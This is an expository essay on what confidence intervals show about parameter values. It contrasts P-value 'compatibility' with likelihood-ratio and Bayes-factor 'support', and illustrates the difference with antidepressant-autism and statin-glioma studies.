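# Compatibility versus support: what a confidence interval can and cannot say about the evidence for a parameter value

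## Two questions to ask of a parameter value

A confidence interval is a range of numbers that researchers report with an estimate to show how precisely their data estimate an unknown quantity, called a parameter. A trial of a blood-pressure drug might report an average benefit of 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 7. A parameter may be an average difference between two groups, a ratio of death rates or the mass of a particle, and each number it could take is a parameter value. Jerzy Neyman worked out the theory of these intervals in the 1930s, and they are now standard in medicine and much of social science. Statisticians still disagree about what an interval lets a reader conclude about any particular value, inside or outside the range.

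Much of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. The first is how badly the data fit a given parameter value, and the second is whether they fit it better than some other value. To answer the first, a statistician needs the value, the data and some assumptions about how the data arose. The second also requires another value to compare it with. The answer to one question does not determine the answer to the other, because a value may fit the data tolerably but no better than many others, or fit them badly but still better than its only serious rival.

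### From one test to an interval

The usual answer to the first question is a P-value. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) describe two imaginary trials of a treatment that differ only in precision. The observed difference between the treatment groups is exactly 3 in both. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is 2 in trial A and 1 in trial B. Suppose that the chance errors follow a normal distribution, the bell curve.

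In trial A, a value of 0 means that the treatment makes no difference. If 0 were correct, repeated trials of this design would give estimates scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The actual estimate is 3 away from 0, or 1.5 standard errors. About 13% of those repeated trials would give an estimate at least that far from 0 in either direction, so the P-value for 0 is 0.13. In general, a P-value is the probability of getting a test statistic (here, the distance in standard errors) at least as extreme as the observed one, if the tested value and the background assumptions were correct.

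The background assumptions are everything the calculation takes as given besides the tested value, such as random allocation of patients, no uncontrolled bias, and normally distributed errors. Greenland and colleagues add one that textbooks tend to omit: nobody chose the result for publication because of its P-value. A small P-value indicates that the data fit poorly with the tested value and the background assumptions taken together, but it does not show which of them is wrong.

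Researchers mostly test only 0, but a P-value can be calculated for any candidate value. In trial A, the value 1 is one standard error from the estimate and has a P-value of 0.32. The value 3 is the estimate itself and has a P-value of 1. The value 6 is as far from the estimate as 0 is, so both have a P-value of 0.13. At 7, the P-value is 0.046. The curve that gives the P-value for every candidate is called the P-value function. It peaks at the estimate and falls on both sides. Trial A's curve is above 0.05 from −0.92 to 6.92. This range is the 95% confidence interval, the set of values that a test with a cutoff of 0.05 would not reject. Trial B's curve has the same peak but is half as wide. Its interval runs from 1.04 to 4.96 and excludes 0, which has a P-value of 0.003.

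On this reading, an interval summarizes the results of very many tests, which is why Greenland and others now prefer the name "compatibility interval". The summary loses a good deal of information about individual values. In trial A, the values 3 and 6.9 both lie inside the interval, though their P-values are 1 and 0.051. The values 6.9 and 7 fall on opposite sides of the boundary, though their P-values are nearly equal.

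### What Neyman's guarantee covers

In *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937), Neyman gave a different reason for building intervals this way. When the tested value and the background assumptions are correct, a properly constructed P-value is 0.05 or less in 5% of studies. The true value lies inside the interval exactly when its P-value is above 0.05, which happens in the other 95% of studies. So if researchers compute 95% intervals in many studies whose assumptions hold, about 95% of the intervals will contain the true value. This long-run frequency is called coverage.

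The 95% describes the sequence of intervals that the method produces. Trial A's interval either contains the true difference or it doesn't. Applying the 95% to that single interval is a tempting mistake, which the Psychonomic Society's *Confidence intervals?* calls the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy, using the psychologist Richard Morey's name for it. The article reports that when Neyman explained his theory at the US Department of Agriculture in 1937, the economist Milton Friedman interrupted to ask whether the statement about the method was equivalent to one about the particular interval.

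Suppose two laboratories measure the same quantity and report 95% confidence intervals of 1 to 5 and 6 to 10. This will happen occasionally even when both methods have exactly 95% coverage. But someone who has read both reports cannot give each interval a 95% probability of containing the true value, because the intervals do not overlap and the probabilities would add up to 190%.

To attach a probability to a single interval, an analyst must add a prior distribution, which weights the possible values before the data are seen. The result is a Bayesian credible interval. *Evidential Calibration of Confidence Intervals* (Pawel, Ly and Wagenmakers, 2023) points out that with normal errors and a flat prior, this interval is numerically identical to the confidence interval. That may be why the fallacy so rarely causes visible problems. But a flat prior gives a benefit between 1,000 and 1,001 points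 the same weight as one between 0 and 1, which hardly any drug researcher would consider realistic.

Coverage, then, grades a method of making intervals. It does not answer either question about a particular value.

### Misfit counted in coin tosses

P-values answer the first question on an awkward scale, squeezed between 0 and 1. Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, propose converting them into coin tosses. Imagine that you are about to bet on tails and want to check that the tossing does not favour heads. You try *s* tosses and all of them come up heads. Fair tossing would produce that with probability (½)ˢ. One head in one toss is no ground for suspicion, but ten out of ten, with a chance of about one in a thousand, certainly is. For any P-value *p* one can ask what run of heads would be equally improbable. Solving *p* = (½)ˢ gives

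*s* = −log₂(*p*).

This is the S-value, or surprisal, and its unit is the bit.

| P-value | S-value (bits) | Roughly as surprising as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | one head in one fair toss |
| 0.05 | 4.32 | slightly more than four heads in four tosses |
| 0.005 | 7.64 | between seven and eight heads in a row |

Trial A supplies 2.9 bits against the value 0, and trial B supplies 8.5. In bits, the customary cutoff looks modest. Rafi and Greenland remark that few people would recommend a new treatment because all four patients who took it recovered, when half of patients would have recovered without it. Particle physicists require nearly 22 bits before announcing a discovery. Bits also make differences between P-values easier to judge. P-values of 0.9999 and 0.90 differ by about 0.15 bits, while those of 0.10 and 0.0001 differ by about ten.

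Even when the tested value and all the assumptions are correct, the S-value averages 1.44 bits (Greenland and Rafi, 2020, *Technical Issues in the Interpretation of S-values*), so one or two bits against a value is about what noise alone would give. This average applies to valid P-values, meaning those that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 under these conditions.

The coin supplies a familiar benchmark for S-values, but it does not settle how many bits are a lot. *On the Ambiguities of Incompatibility in Frequentist Inference* (2025) rejects any universal scale on which a given *s* is high or low, and ties the judgement to the risks of the bet. The bits measure what *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (2026) calls refutational information, which counts against a hypothesis given the assumptions and the data. They do not measure how rare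 or far-fetched the hypothesis is. Refutation in this sense comes in degrees and is never a logical disproof. An S-value also cannot count in favour of a hypothesis. The value 3 gets the lowest possible S-value, 0, in both trials, which means only that the trials provide no information against it.

### Comparing one value with another

In 1777 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli imagined that either a master archer or an untalented novice had been shooting at a target. The shots cluster around the bull's-eye, which would be very improbable if the novice had fired them and far less improbable if the master had. We therefore favour the master, even though we don't know how probable it was that the master would shoot. Ian Hacking (1972) retells the story as an early case of reasoning from likelihood alone, in a review of *Likelihood*, a book by the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards.

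The likelihood of a parameter value is the probability, or probability density, of the observed data if that value is correct. It is not the probability that the value is correct. Unlike a P-value, it does not include more extreme results that did not occur. In trial A, the likelihood of 0 is the height at 3 of a bell curve centred on 0, which is 32% of the peak height. For the value 3, the curve is centred on 3, so the height there is 100% of the peak. A likelihood ratio is one likelihood divided by another. Here, the value 3 predicted the data about 3.1 times as well as 0 did.

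Hacking's *Logic of Statistical Inference* (1965) had turned this kind of reasoning into a principle, the law of likelihood. Under this law, the data better support whichever of two hypotheses has the greater likelihood, provided both are consistent with what is already known. Hacking's law only ranks hypotheses. Later statements of it, such as that in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, add that the ratio of the two likelihoods measures how strong the evidence is.

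Hacking himself came to doubt that addition. Suppose an army numbers its tanks from 1 upwards and the enemy captures number 2176. If the army built *N* tanks, each had a 1-in-*N* chance of being the one captured, so the likelihood is greatest at *N* = 2176, the smallest possible total. The likelihood there is 3000/2176, or 1.38, times the likelihood at *N* = 3000. A length measurement with normal errors can give the same ratio for two candidate lengths. Hacking saw no compelling reason to call the evidence equally strong in both cases. Edwards answered that people learn what such numbers mean by using them, much as a visitor from a Fahrenheit country learns what 30°C feels like. That might give a scientist a feel for likelihood ratios in genetics, but it does not show that this feel also applies to the tank example.

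Another objection is to the ranking itself. If a coin is tossed six times and the order of heads and tails is recorded, the hypothesis that God ordained exactly that sequence gives it a probability of 1, while fair tossing gives it 1/64. By the law of likelihood, the data favour the first hypothesis 64 to 1, whichever sequence came up. *St. Augustine’s question* (2022) makes this objection and concludes that likelihoods always favour the most deterministic hypothesis available.

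A good reply requires more than likelihoods. Nobody had singled out that sequence before the tosses. A believer in providence with no idea which sequence God had chosen would have had to assign equal probability to all 64 possible sequences. The average likelihood of the providence hypothesis is then 1/64, the same as for fair tossing, so the tosses favor neither hypothesis.

Such an averaged comparison is a Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio in which a hypothesis that allows many values is represented by its average likelihood, weighted by a prior distribution. In trial A, suppose that the rival to 0 is "the benefit is either 3 or 9", with equal weight on each. Relative to the peak, the likelihoods are 1 for the value 3 and 0.011 for the value 9, which average 0.506. The likelihood for the value 0 is 0.325, so the Bayes factor against 0 is 0.506/0.325, or about 1.6. The ratio for the value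 3 alone is higher, at 3.1, because giving weight to values that fit the data poorly lowers a hypothesis's average likelihood.

Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers (2026), in *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values*, read the Bayes factor as the number by which a rational observer should multiply the odds between two hypotheses:

odds after the data = odds before the data × Bayes factor.

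From here on, "support" means evidence for one parameter value over a stated alternative. Cutting the P-value function gives a confidence interval. Similarly, collecting the values that are supported over a given alternative by at least a chosen factor gives what Pawel and colleagues call a support interval.

### Formulas for a normal error

When the error in an estimate is normal, four short formulas cover most of the arithmetic:

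*z* = (estimate − tested value) / standard error

*p* = 2Φ(−|*z*|)

*s* = −log₂(*p*)

likelihood ratio of the best-fitting value over the tested value = exp(*z*²/2)

Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, and the factor of 2 accounts for deviations in both directions. The last formula holds because the height of the bell curve *z* standard errors from its peak is exp(−*z*²/2) times the height at the peak. The best-fitting value is the estimate itself, where *z* = 0.

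| Trial and tested value | *z* | P-value | S-value (bits) | Best-fitting value over this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, value 0 | 1.5 | 0.13 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| A, value 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, value 6 | −1.5 | 0.13 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| A, value 9 | −3 | 0.003 | 8.5 | 90 |
| B, value 0 | 3 | 0.003 | 8.5 | 90 |

Each column in this table determines the others, apart from the sign of *z*. A P-value of 0.5 corresponds to a ratio of 1.26, a P-value of 0.05 to 6.83 and a P-value of 0.005 to 51.4. Anyone who knows *p* can therefore work out a likelihood ratio without looking at the data again. A P-value does not by itself settle how a parameter value compares with other values, though this correspondence can make it seem to.

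But that ratio always compares a value with the best-fitting one, which is unknown until the data are in. When the scientific question supplies the rival value instead, both values' distances from the estimate matter. The likelihood ratio of value *a* over value *b* is exp((*z_b*² − *z_a*²)/2). In trial A, the value 0 has a P-value of 0.13 whatever it is compared with, but the data favour 0 over 9 by a factor of 29, do not distinguish 0 from 6, and favour 3 over 0 by a factor of 3.1. So the test's failure to reject 0 does not, by itself, support any particular value. In trial B, there are 8.5 bits against 0, and the data strongly favour 3 over 0. Yet if the only other plausible value were −1, meaning that the treatment does harm, the same data would favour 0 by a factor of 33.

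A rival hypothesis that covers many values weakens the link further. At a P-value of 0.05, the likelihood ratio favouring the best-fitting value over the tested value is 6.83, but the Bayes factor against the tested value can be no higher than 2.46 for a wide class of prior distributions. Greenland and Rafi cite this bound, as do Aust and colleagues. Even a ratio of 6.83 is weak evidence on the statistician Richard Royall's scale, one of several verbal scales that Pawel and colleagues compare, which applies that label to ratios between 4 and 8. A value at the edge of a 95% interval is therefore only weakly disfavoured, even when compared with the single value that fits the data best.

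### Who asks which question

*E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) sorts theories of statistical evidence into error-probability, likelihood and Bayesian traditions. The traditions differ most sharply on whether there can be evidence against a hypothesis taken by itself.

Ronald Fisher, who made the P-value popular, thought there could be evidence against a parameter value. David Cox belongs on this side too. Rafi and Greenland quote the textbook he wrote with David Hinkley, which says that an interval chiefly shows which parameter values are "consistent with the data". Sander Greenland has taken the idea furthest by measuring the information against each value in bits. Neyman shares their tradition but doesn't fit easily in this group, because his strict followers treat a P-value as an input to a decision rule and not as a measure of evidence.

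Hacking, Edwards and Royall think only the second question is about evidence. So do Harold Jeffreys, who developed the Bayes factor in the 1930s, and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, its most active advocate in psychology, though they are willing to weight the values by a prior, which the likelihood school prefers to avoid. Aust and colleagues, including Wagenmakers, propose using "surprise" for what a P-value measures and "evidence" for what a Bayes factor measures. Fisher is harder to place, because from time to time he urged that relative likelihoods were the natural way to relate hypotheses to evidence. When Jeffreys told him there was nothing wrong with adopting likelihood as a basic axiom, he considered the idea "wistfully", in Edwards's word, but never committed to it.

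Greenland refuses to speak of support because, as Rafi and Greenland argue, any number of different background assumptions would give the tested value the same P-value or a larger one, and the data cannot distinguish between them. Data can therefore support a value only relative to assumptions that somebody has decided to hold fixed. They think such claims are best avoided, whether they rest on a P-value or a Bayes factor. Refutation also depends on assumptions. The 8.5 bits in trial B count against the value 0 only if the trial ran as described. Rafi and Greenland accept this, so they count the bits against the value and the assumptions together. A high S-value may then reflect a real effect or a badly run trial.

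## Antidepressants in pregnancy and autism: an interval read as degrees of compatibility

In 2017 Hilary Brown and colleagues published a study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* on whether autism is more common among children whose mothers filled prescriptions for serotonergic antidepressants while pregnant. The health records they used covered 2,837 such pregnancies, and about 2% of the children were diagnosed with autism. The parameter was a hazard ratio, which here is the rate of new diagnoses among exposed children divided by the rate among unexposed children. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio of 2 means exposed children are diagnosed at twice the rate.

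Women who take antidepressants differ from other women in ways that may be linked to autism in their children. These differences can create or hide an association, which epidemiologists call confounding. Brown and colleagues first adjusted for differences such as the mother's age, neighbourhood income and psychiatric history, and found a ratio of 1.59, with a 95% interval from 1.17 to 2.17. They then adjusted with a propensity score, which uses those variables and others to estimate how likely each woman was to receive the drug. This gave a ratio of 1.61, with an interval from 0.997 to 2.59. Because this interval barely includes 1, they concluded that exposure was "not associated with autism spectrum disorder in the child", though they added that they could not rule out a causal link. News reports repeated that there was no association.

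But the association was still there. The second adjustment barely changed the ratio, but widened the interval enough to reach 1. The 61% excess was also close to the 70% the same researchers had reported from earlier studies.

### Six hazard ratios on one scale

Rafi and Greenland reanalysed the second result by testing several hazard ratios instead of only 1. The error in a hazard ratio is roughly normal on the log scale, so the formulas for a normal error apply to the logarithms of the ratios. The estimate, 1.61, has a natural logarithm of 0.476, and the width of the interval implies a standard error of 0.2435. The logarithm of 1 is 0, which is 1.955 standard errors from the estimate. A hazard ratio of 1 is therefore just inside the interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

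| Hazard ratio | P-value | S-value (bits) | Best-fitting value over this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (halving) | 0.0000016 | 19.3 | 100,000 |
| 1 (no association) | 0.0505 | 4.31 | 6.77 |
| 1.61 (the estimate) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 (doubling) | 0.373 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| 3 (tripling) | 0.011 | 6.56 | 26.2 |
| 5 (quintupling) | 0.0000033 | 18.2 | 50,000 |

The data provide about as much information against a ratio of 1 as four heads in four tosses provide against fair tossing. They provide little more information against a ratio of 2 than one head in one toss would. The ratio above the estimate that fits the data as badly as 1 is about 1.61 × 1.61, which Rafi and Greenland put at 2.58, so there is less information against every ratio between 1 and 2.58 than against 1. There are only 0.3 bits of information against the 70% increase from earlier studies. Within the 95% interval, only a very narrow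 range at each end fits worse than 1. When Brown and colleagues reported "no association", they had therefore chosen one of the least compatible values in their interval.

Rafi and Greenland recommend showing intervals at several levels, or the whole curve, so that readers can see these differences. The 75% interval, which contains the values with less than 2 bits against them, runs from 1.22 to 2.13 and excludes 1. The 99% interval, with a limit of 6.64 bits, runs from 0.86 to 3.01. They also suggest that the original article could have reported that a 61% elevation remained after adjustment and that every hypothesis from no elevation to a 160% increase had a P-value above 0.05. It could then have described the results as imprecise but consistent with the earlier studies, and noted that uncontrolled bias might explain some or all of the association.

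The height of the P-value curve at a given ratio is not the probability of that ratio, even though the curve looks like a probability distribution. Rafi and Greenland point out that complete fabrication of the data is always compatible with the data, but in a large study with many people collecting the data, it is too implausible to be worth mentioning. The curve cannot show this difference between compatibility and plausibility, because plausibility depends on what people know from outside the study.

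### Is a doubling better supported than no association?

In the last column of the table, the best-fitting ratio predicted the data 6.77 times as well as a ratio of 1 did, and 1.49 times as well as a ratio of 2 did. A doubling therefore predicted the data about 4.5 times as well as no association (6.77/1.49), which is weak support on Royall's scale. Someone who began with odds of 10 to 1 for no association over a doubling should still favour no association, by 2.2 to 1.

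A likelihood ratio of 4.5 is 2.2 bits on a base-2 logarithmic scale. The S-values of the two hypotheses differ by 2.9 bits, but this difference does not measure the strength of the evidence for a doubling over no association, even though it is also in bits and compares the same two values. Reading it as a likelihood ratio would overstate that evidence as 7.4 to 1.

The numbers differ because the P-values for the two hypotheses include different sets of extreme results. The P-value for 1 is the probability of an estimate of 1.61 or more, or of 0.62 or less, if the true ratio is 1. The P-value for 2 is the probability of an estimate of 1.61 or less, or of 2.48 or more, if the true ratio is 2. Subtracting the S-values therefore compares the probabilities of two different events, whereas a likelihood ratio compares how probable the two hypotheses make the same event, the estimate that the researchers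 got.

The two kinds of bits also don't convert at a fixed rate. When two values have S-values exactly one bit apart, the data favour the better-fitting value by 1.26 to 1 if the P-values are 1 and 0.5, but by 1.8 to 1 if they are 0.05 and 0.025. In 704 published t-tests, which compare averages, Aust and colleagues found that the surprise was considerably larger than the Bayesian evidence against the tested value, and that the relation between them varied with sample size.

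Compatibility and support rank single values of the hazard ratio in the same order, but they can disagree when a hypothesis covers a range. Greenland (2023), in *Divergence vs. Decision P-values*, gives a range the highest P-value of any value inside it. The hypothesis that the ratio lies between ½ and 2 contains the estimate, so its S-value is 0. With prior weight spread evenly over the range on the log scale, its average likelihood is 36% of the peak. The likelihood of the value 1 is 15% of the peak, so the Bayes factor favours the range by 2.4 to 1. If the range is widened to run from 1/16 to 16, its S-value is still 0, compared with 4.31 bits for the value 1. But its average likelihood falls to 11% of the peak, so the Bayes factor now favours the value 1 by 1.3 to 1.

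Greenland uses the highest P-value in the range because a hypothesis that claims less should never have more information against it. In 1996, the statistician Mark Schervish showed that P-values from tests designed to reject false hypotheses as often as possible can break this rule. When the estimate lies outside a range, the P-value from such a test is the average of the P-values at the range's two ends. In the antidepressant data, the range from 0.5 to 1 would get a P-value of 0.025, half that of the value 1 alone, even though saying that the ratio lies in this range claims less than saying that it is exactly 1.

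Schervish concluded that P-values are incoherent as measures of support. Greenland replies that the incoherence comes from building P-values to serve decision rules. Taking the highest P-value in the range removes it, and in this kind of example changes the S-value by at most one bit. He also thinks that Schervish wanted something no statistic can provide, because support always depends on which alternatives one allows. A coherent P-value for a range still measures only misfit. For example, the range from 1/16 to 16 has a coherent S-value of 0, but that value reflects only the best-fitting ratio in the range.

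### What the 4.31 bits count against

The interpretation of all these figures assumes that the propensity score removed the confounding and that the other background assumptions hold. Greenland, Rafi and colleagues (2022), in *To Aid Scientific Inference, Emphasize Unconditional Compatibility Descriptions of Statistics*, call this the conditional reading, in which the 4.31 bits count against a hazard ratio of 1. They prefer the unconditional reading, in which the bits count against the hazard ratio of 1 and the assumptions taken together.

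They illustrate the difference with two sentences. One states that if the study is valid, the drug must be effective. The other states that either the study is invalid or the drug must be effective. The two are logically equivalent, and the calculations are the same under both readings, but a reader considers more explanations under the unconditional one. On the conditional reading, the ratio of 1.61 came from a real association, from chance or from both. The unconditional reading adds confounding that the adjustment missed, errors in the records, mistakes in the computer code and the possibility that researchers emphasized one analysis over another because of its P-value. On this last possibility, Greenland and colleagues mention how Brown and colleagues discussed their two results. The physicists who once reported neutrinos travelling faster than light had found a real conflict between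 their data and their model, but it arose because they had wrongly assumed that their equipment worked.

A made-up figure for confounding shows how much this matters in the antidepressant study. Suppose the confounding remaining after adjustment multiplies the hazard ratio by 1.3. A drug with no effect would then produce a ratio of 1.3, and a drug that doubles the rate of autism would produce 2.6. The published estimate and standard error give the following results.

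| Leftover confounding multiplies the ratio by | Bits against no drug effect | Bits against a doubling by the drug | The data favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 4.3 | 1.4 | a doubling, 4.5 to 1 |
| 1.14 | 2.7 | 2.7 | neither |
| 1.3 | 1.4 | 4.3 | no effect, 4.7 to 1 |

A bias of 14% eliminates the advantage of a doubling over no effect, and a bias of 30% reverses it. Greenland and colleagues therefore reject the idea that the 4.31 bits measure information in favour of a harmful drug effect. The bits would measure that only if the whole excess came from the drug and chance alone. A Bayes factor would depend on the same assumption.

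A Bayesian can answer that uncertainty about assumptions belongs in the calculation. Suppose an analyst gives equal weight to no leftover confounding and to leftover confounding by a factor of 1.3. The average likelihoods of no effect and of a doubling are then almost identical, with a Bayes factor of 1.01. This seems a sensible summary of the evidence for someone that unsure about the adjustment. But the analyst chose the equal weights, and they cannot be checked against the study's data. Greenland and colleagues make this objection to bias analysis in general, and they doubt that most research teams could do such analysis properly. Their alternative requires no such weights, but it gives no estimate of how much the possible bias matters.

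Their argument also separates refutation from support less than they suggest, because the bits against "no drug effect" in the table are just as sensitive to confounding as the likelihood ratio is. The unconditional reading deals with this by treating the bits as evidence against a whole package, the value together with the assumptions. Support can be treated the same way. The data favour the package "the drug doubles the rate and no confounding remains" over the package "the drug has no effect and no confounding remains" by 4.5 to 1, whether or not either package is correct. Greenland and colleagues come close to accepting this when they write that rival models need to be compared with each other, as in likelihood and Bayesian methods, as well as tested one at a time. We can't draw a conclusion about the drug alone from either measure unless we are willing to rule out some of the possible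 biases.

### Confidence, uncertainty or compatibility?

When Neyman presented confidence intervals to the Royal Statistical Society in 1934, Arthur Bowley replied that he was "not at all sure that the 'confidence' is not a confidence trick". In *Are confidence intervals better termed "uncertainty intervals"?* (2019), Gelman and Greenland agree that the name "confidence interval" should be replaced but disagree about what to replace it with.

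Andrew Gelman, a statistician and political scientist, prefers the term "uncertainty interval". He thinks that the word "confidence" encourages the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy. A popular science book he had recently reviewed defined confidence intervals but then described them as indicating "the level of confidence in the results". "Uncertainty interval" also fits better because a wider interval means more uncertainty and less confidence. The term suits forecasting too, where uncertainty about a parameter carries over into predictions. Gelman thinks that expressing uncertainty is the most legitimate reason to calculate an interval, whether by Neyman's methods or by others.

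Greenland objects that the term "uncertainty interval" implies that the interval accounts for the important sources of uncertainty, when the usual calculation leaves out uncontrolled confounding, measurement error, selective analysis and corrupted data. He calls this "uncertainty laundering", a phrase he takes from an earlier article by Gelman himself. "Compatibility interval" is meant to imply only that the values inside the interval have P-values above 0.05 under the assumptions of the analysis.

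For the antidepressant study, Greenland's term "compatibility interval" is better than Gelman's "uncertainty interval". If leftover confounding multiplied the ratio by 1.3, the interval for the drug's own effect would run from 0.77 to 1.99, not from 0.997 to 2.59. A reader who took the published interval to express all the uncertainty about the drug would be misled. Gelman acknowledges that the true value may lie outside an interval because model assumptions fail. But researchers usually calculate the kind of interval that Greenland's term describes, even though they ought to calculate one that fits Gelman's.

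Pawel and colleagues call it "debatable" to describe the values in a confidence interval as compatible with a particular data set, because the confidence level belongs to a procedure over many replications. This is a good objection to inferring compatibility from coverage, but Greenland and colleagues build the interval from P-values instead. They compare a P-value to a student's percentile on an admissions test, which locates one score among all the scores without requiring the student to sit the test repeatedly. For the antidepressant interval, both methods give the same numbers, so the long-run guarantee does not prevent us from also reading the interval as a range of compatible values. Still, a P-value locates the data among results that the model could have produced, and people who think that only the actual data matter will not find it a satisfying measure of fit. Pawel and colleagues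 themselves introduce support intervals as a way to find values that are "relatively compatible" with the data.

Some ecologists have proposed that authors describe P-values as providing weak, moderate or strong evidence. Amrhein and Greenland, in *Rewriting results in the language of compatibility* (2022), think this would do more good than harm. They concede that P-values usually track likelihood ratios well, but they object to phrases such as "strong evidence for" an association, because P-values do not measure support. They also expect readers to mistake "no evidence about the direction of an association" for "no association", the same mistake made in the antidepressant study.

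### A new yes-or-no label

The word "compatible" can mislead in the same way. Greenland describes all the values in a 95% interval as "highly compatible" with the data. By that standard, a hazard ratio of 1 is highly compatible with the antidepressant data, since the 4.31 bits against it are just below the limit of 4.32. The estimate itself, with no bits against it, gets the same label. An author who wanted to report "no association" could write that the data were highly compatible with no association. Readers could correct that impression from Rafi and Greenland's table, but not from the label alone.

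Alessandro Rovetta criticizes significance testing and supports the change to compatibility language. In *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability*, he reports that some authors now call values inside the interval compatible and values outside it incompatible, which reproduces the old division into accepted and rejected. In the antidepressant study, this usage would make a ratio of 2.58 compatible and a ratio of 2.60 incompatible, though the information against them differs by about a tenth of a bit.

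Rovetta thinks the word "incompatible" encourages this mistake. In ordinary use it means that two things cannot exist together, which is not a matter of degree. *On the Ambiguities of Incompatibility in Frequentist Inference* points out that any result a model allows is, strictly speaking, perfectly compatible with that model, however rare it may be. The two conflict only when an analyst who doubts the model decides the result is too far from what it predicts. Rovetta imagines a drug developer who estimates a risk ratio of 0.63 for a severe side effect, with an interval from 0.40 to 1.00. There are more than 4 bits of information against a ratio of 1.20, which would mean the drug raises the risk. Whether the developer should dismiss that possibility depends partly on how much harm a false sense of safety would do and how much would be lost by abandoning a good drug.

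In the 2025 paper, Rovetta still spoke of degrees of incompatibility. By 2026 he recommended speaking only of more or less compatibility, and he corrected his own earlier wording. He also stopped describing the bits as information against a model and now describes them as information against the model's acceptability for some practical purpose. He argues that the calculation assumes the model is true and so cannot show that it is false. That inference goes too far, because people often assume something to see whether its consequences fit the facts, and a bad fit can be a reason to doubt the assumption. His advice about "incompatible" does not depend on this inference.

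To support the claim that readers interpret negative terms as all-or-nothing, Rovetta counted words in the titles and abstracts of medical articles since 1926. Modifiers of degree, such as "highly", appeared about 12 times as often with "significant" and "significance" as with their negative counterparts. This is evidence of how authors write about significance, but not of how readers understand "incompatible" or whether they would draw better conclusions from a compatibility interval.

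Only an experiment with readers could show that, and Rafi and Greenland had none to report in 2020. They acknowledged "scant empirical evidence" that any of the proposed reforms, including their own, would improve reporting unless editors and reviewers enforced proper interpretation. They had only encouraging informal observations from classrooms, and they called for formal experiments. The antidepressant study gives some reason for their caution, because Brown and colleagues reported the full interval, as reformers had long recommended, and still concluded that there was no association. A fair experiment would be difficult because researchers have had years of practice with the old terms. They would need lessons in using the new ones, and any improvement might then be due to the lessons rather than the words.

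## Statins and brain tumours: what it would take to support "no association"

Statins lower cholesterol, and laboratory studies had suggested that they might also protect against glioma, a type of brain tumour. In *Statin use and risk of glioma*, Seliger, Meier and colleagues (2016) looked for signs of this in British medical records by comparing the prescriptions of 2,469 people with glioma and 24,690 people without it. The parameter was an odds ratio, which is the odds of having taken statins among people with glioma divided by the same odds among people without it. Because glioma is rare, this is almost the same as the rate of glioma among users divided by the rate among non-users, so a ratio of 0.75 means that users develop glioma about 25% less often.

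For people with 90 or more statin prescriptions, the odds ratio was 0.75 compared with non-users (95% interval 0.48 to 1.17). Seliger and colleagues concluded that "use of statins was not associated with risk of glioma". The interval in the antidepressant study barely reached 1, but here 1 is well inside the interval, which makes "no association" look like a much safer conclusion than it is.

### A ratio of 1 fits no better than 0.56

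The natural logarithm of the estimated ratio, 0.75, is −0.288, and the width of the interval implies a standard error of 0.227 on the log scale. A ratio of 1 is therefore 1.27 standard errors above the estimate. Its P-value is 0.21, which corresponds to 2.3 bits of information against it. That is only slightly more surprising than two heads in two tosses of a fair coin, so the study is far from refuting a ratio of 1.

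On the log scale, a ratio of 0.56 (0.75 × 0.75) is as far below the estimate of 0.75 as 1 is above it. It has the same P-value and likelihood as 1, and the same 2.3 bits of information against it. If having only 2.3 bits against a ratio were enough to establish it, the data would establish both that statin users have the same risk as everyone else and that their risk is 44% lower. These conclusions contradict each other, so having so few bits against a ratio does not establish it.

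| Odds ratio | P-value | S-value (bits) | Compared with a ratio of 1, the data favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (halving) | 0.074 | 3.7 | 1, by 2.2 to 1 |
| 0.56 | 0.21 | 2.3 | neither |
| 0.75 (the estimate) | 1 | 0 | 0.75, by 2.2 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.4 | 0.8, by 2.1 to 1 |
| 1 (no association) | 0.21 | 2.3 | – |
| 1.25 | 0.025 | 5.3 | 1, by 5.6 to 1 |

In their guide to misinterpretations, Greenland and colleagues point out that any P-value below 1 means some value other than the tested one is more compatible with the data. They add that a large P-value often indicates only that the data cannot distinguish among many competing hypotheses. The width of the confidence interval shows when this has happened. The statin interval runs from a halving of the odds to a 17% increase.

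The likelihoods don't support "no association" either. The data are 2.2 times as probable under a ratio of 1 as under a ratio of 0.5, but they are also 2.2 times as probable under 0.75 as under 1. Even an estimate of exactly 1, with the same standard error, would have given an interval from 0.64 to 1.56, which does not exclude a reduction of a third.

### Three studies that agreed

Seliger and colleagues also wrote that their findings "do not support previous sparse evidence of a possible inverse association". Two earlier studies had reported odds ratios of 0.72 (interval 0.52 to 1.00) and 0.76 (interval 0.59 to 0.98). The new estimate of 0.75 falls between them. In *Meta-statistics*, Greenland (2026) uses the case as an example of people claiming that results refute each other when they agree perfectly. He combines the three studies and gets an odds ratio of 0.75 (interval 0.62 to 0.90,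 P = 0.0016).

The usual way to combine estimates is to average their logarithms, giving more weight to the more precise ones. When combined this way, the two earlier studies provide 8.0 bits against a ratio of 1, and adding the new study raises that to 9.3. The new study therefore slightly strengthened the earlier evidence that it supposedly failed to support. Its data favour the combined earlier estimate over 1 by only 2.2 to 1, so it would have been accurate to say that the new results were consistent with the old ones but too imprecise to add much.

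The second of those earlier studies, the Danish *Use of statins and risk of glioma*, found an odds ratio of 0.71, with an interval from 0.44 to 1.15, among patients on the most intensive statin treatment. The Danish researchers reported this as part of an inverse relation between statins and glioma, while Seliger and colleagues reported an almost identical interval in the British study as no association.

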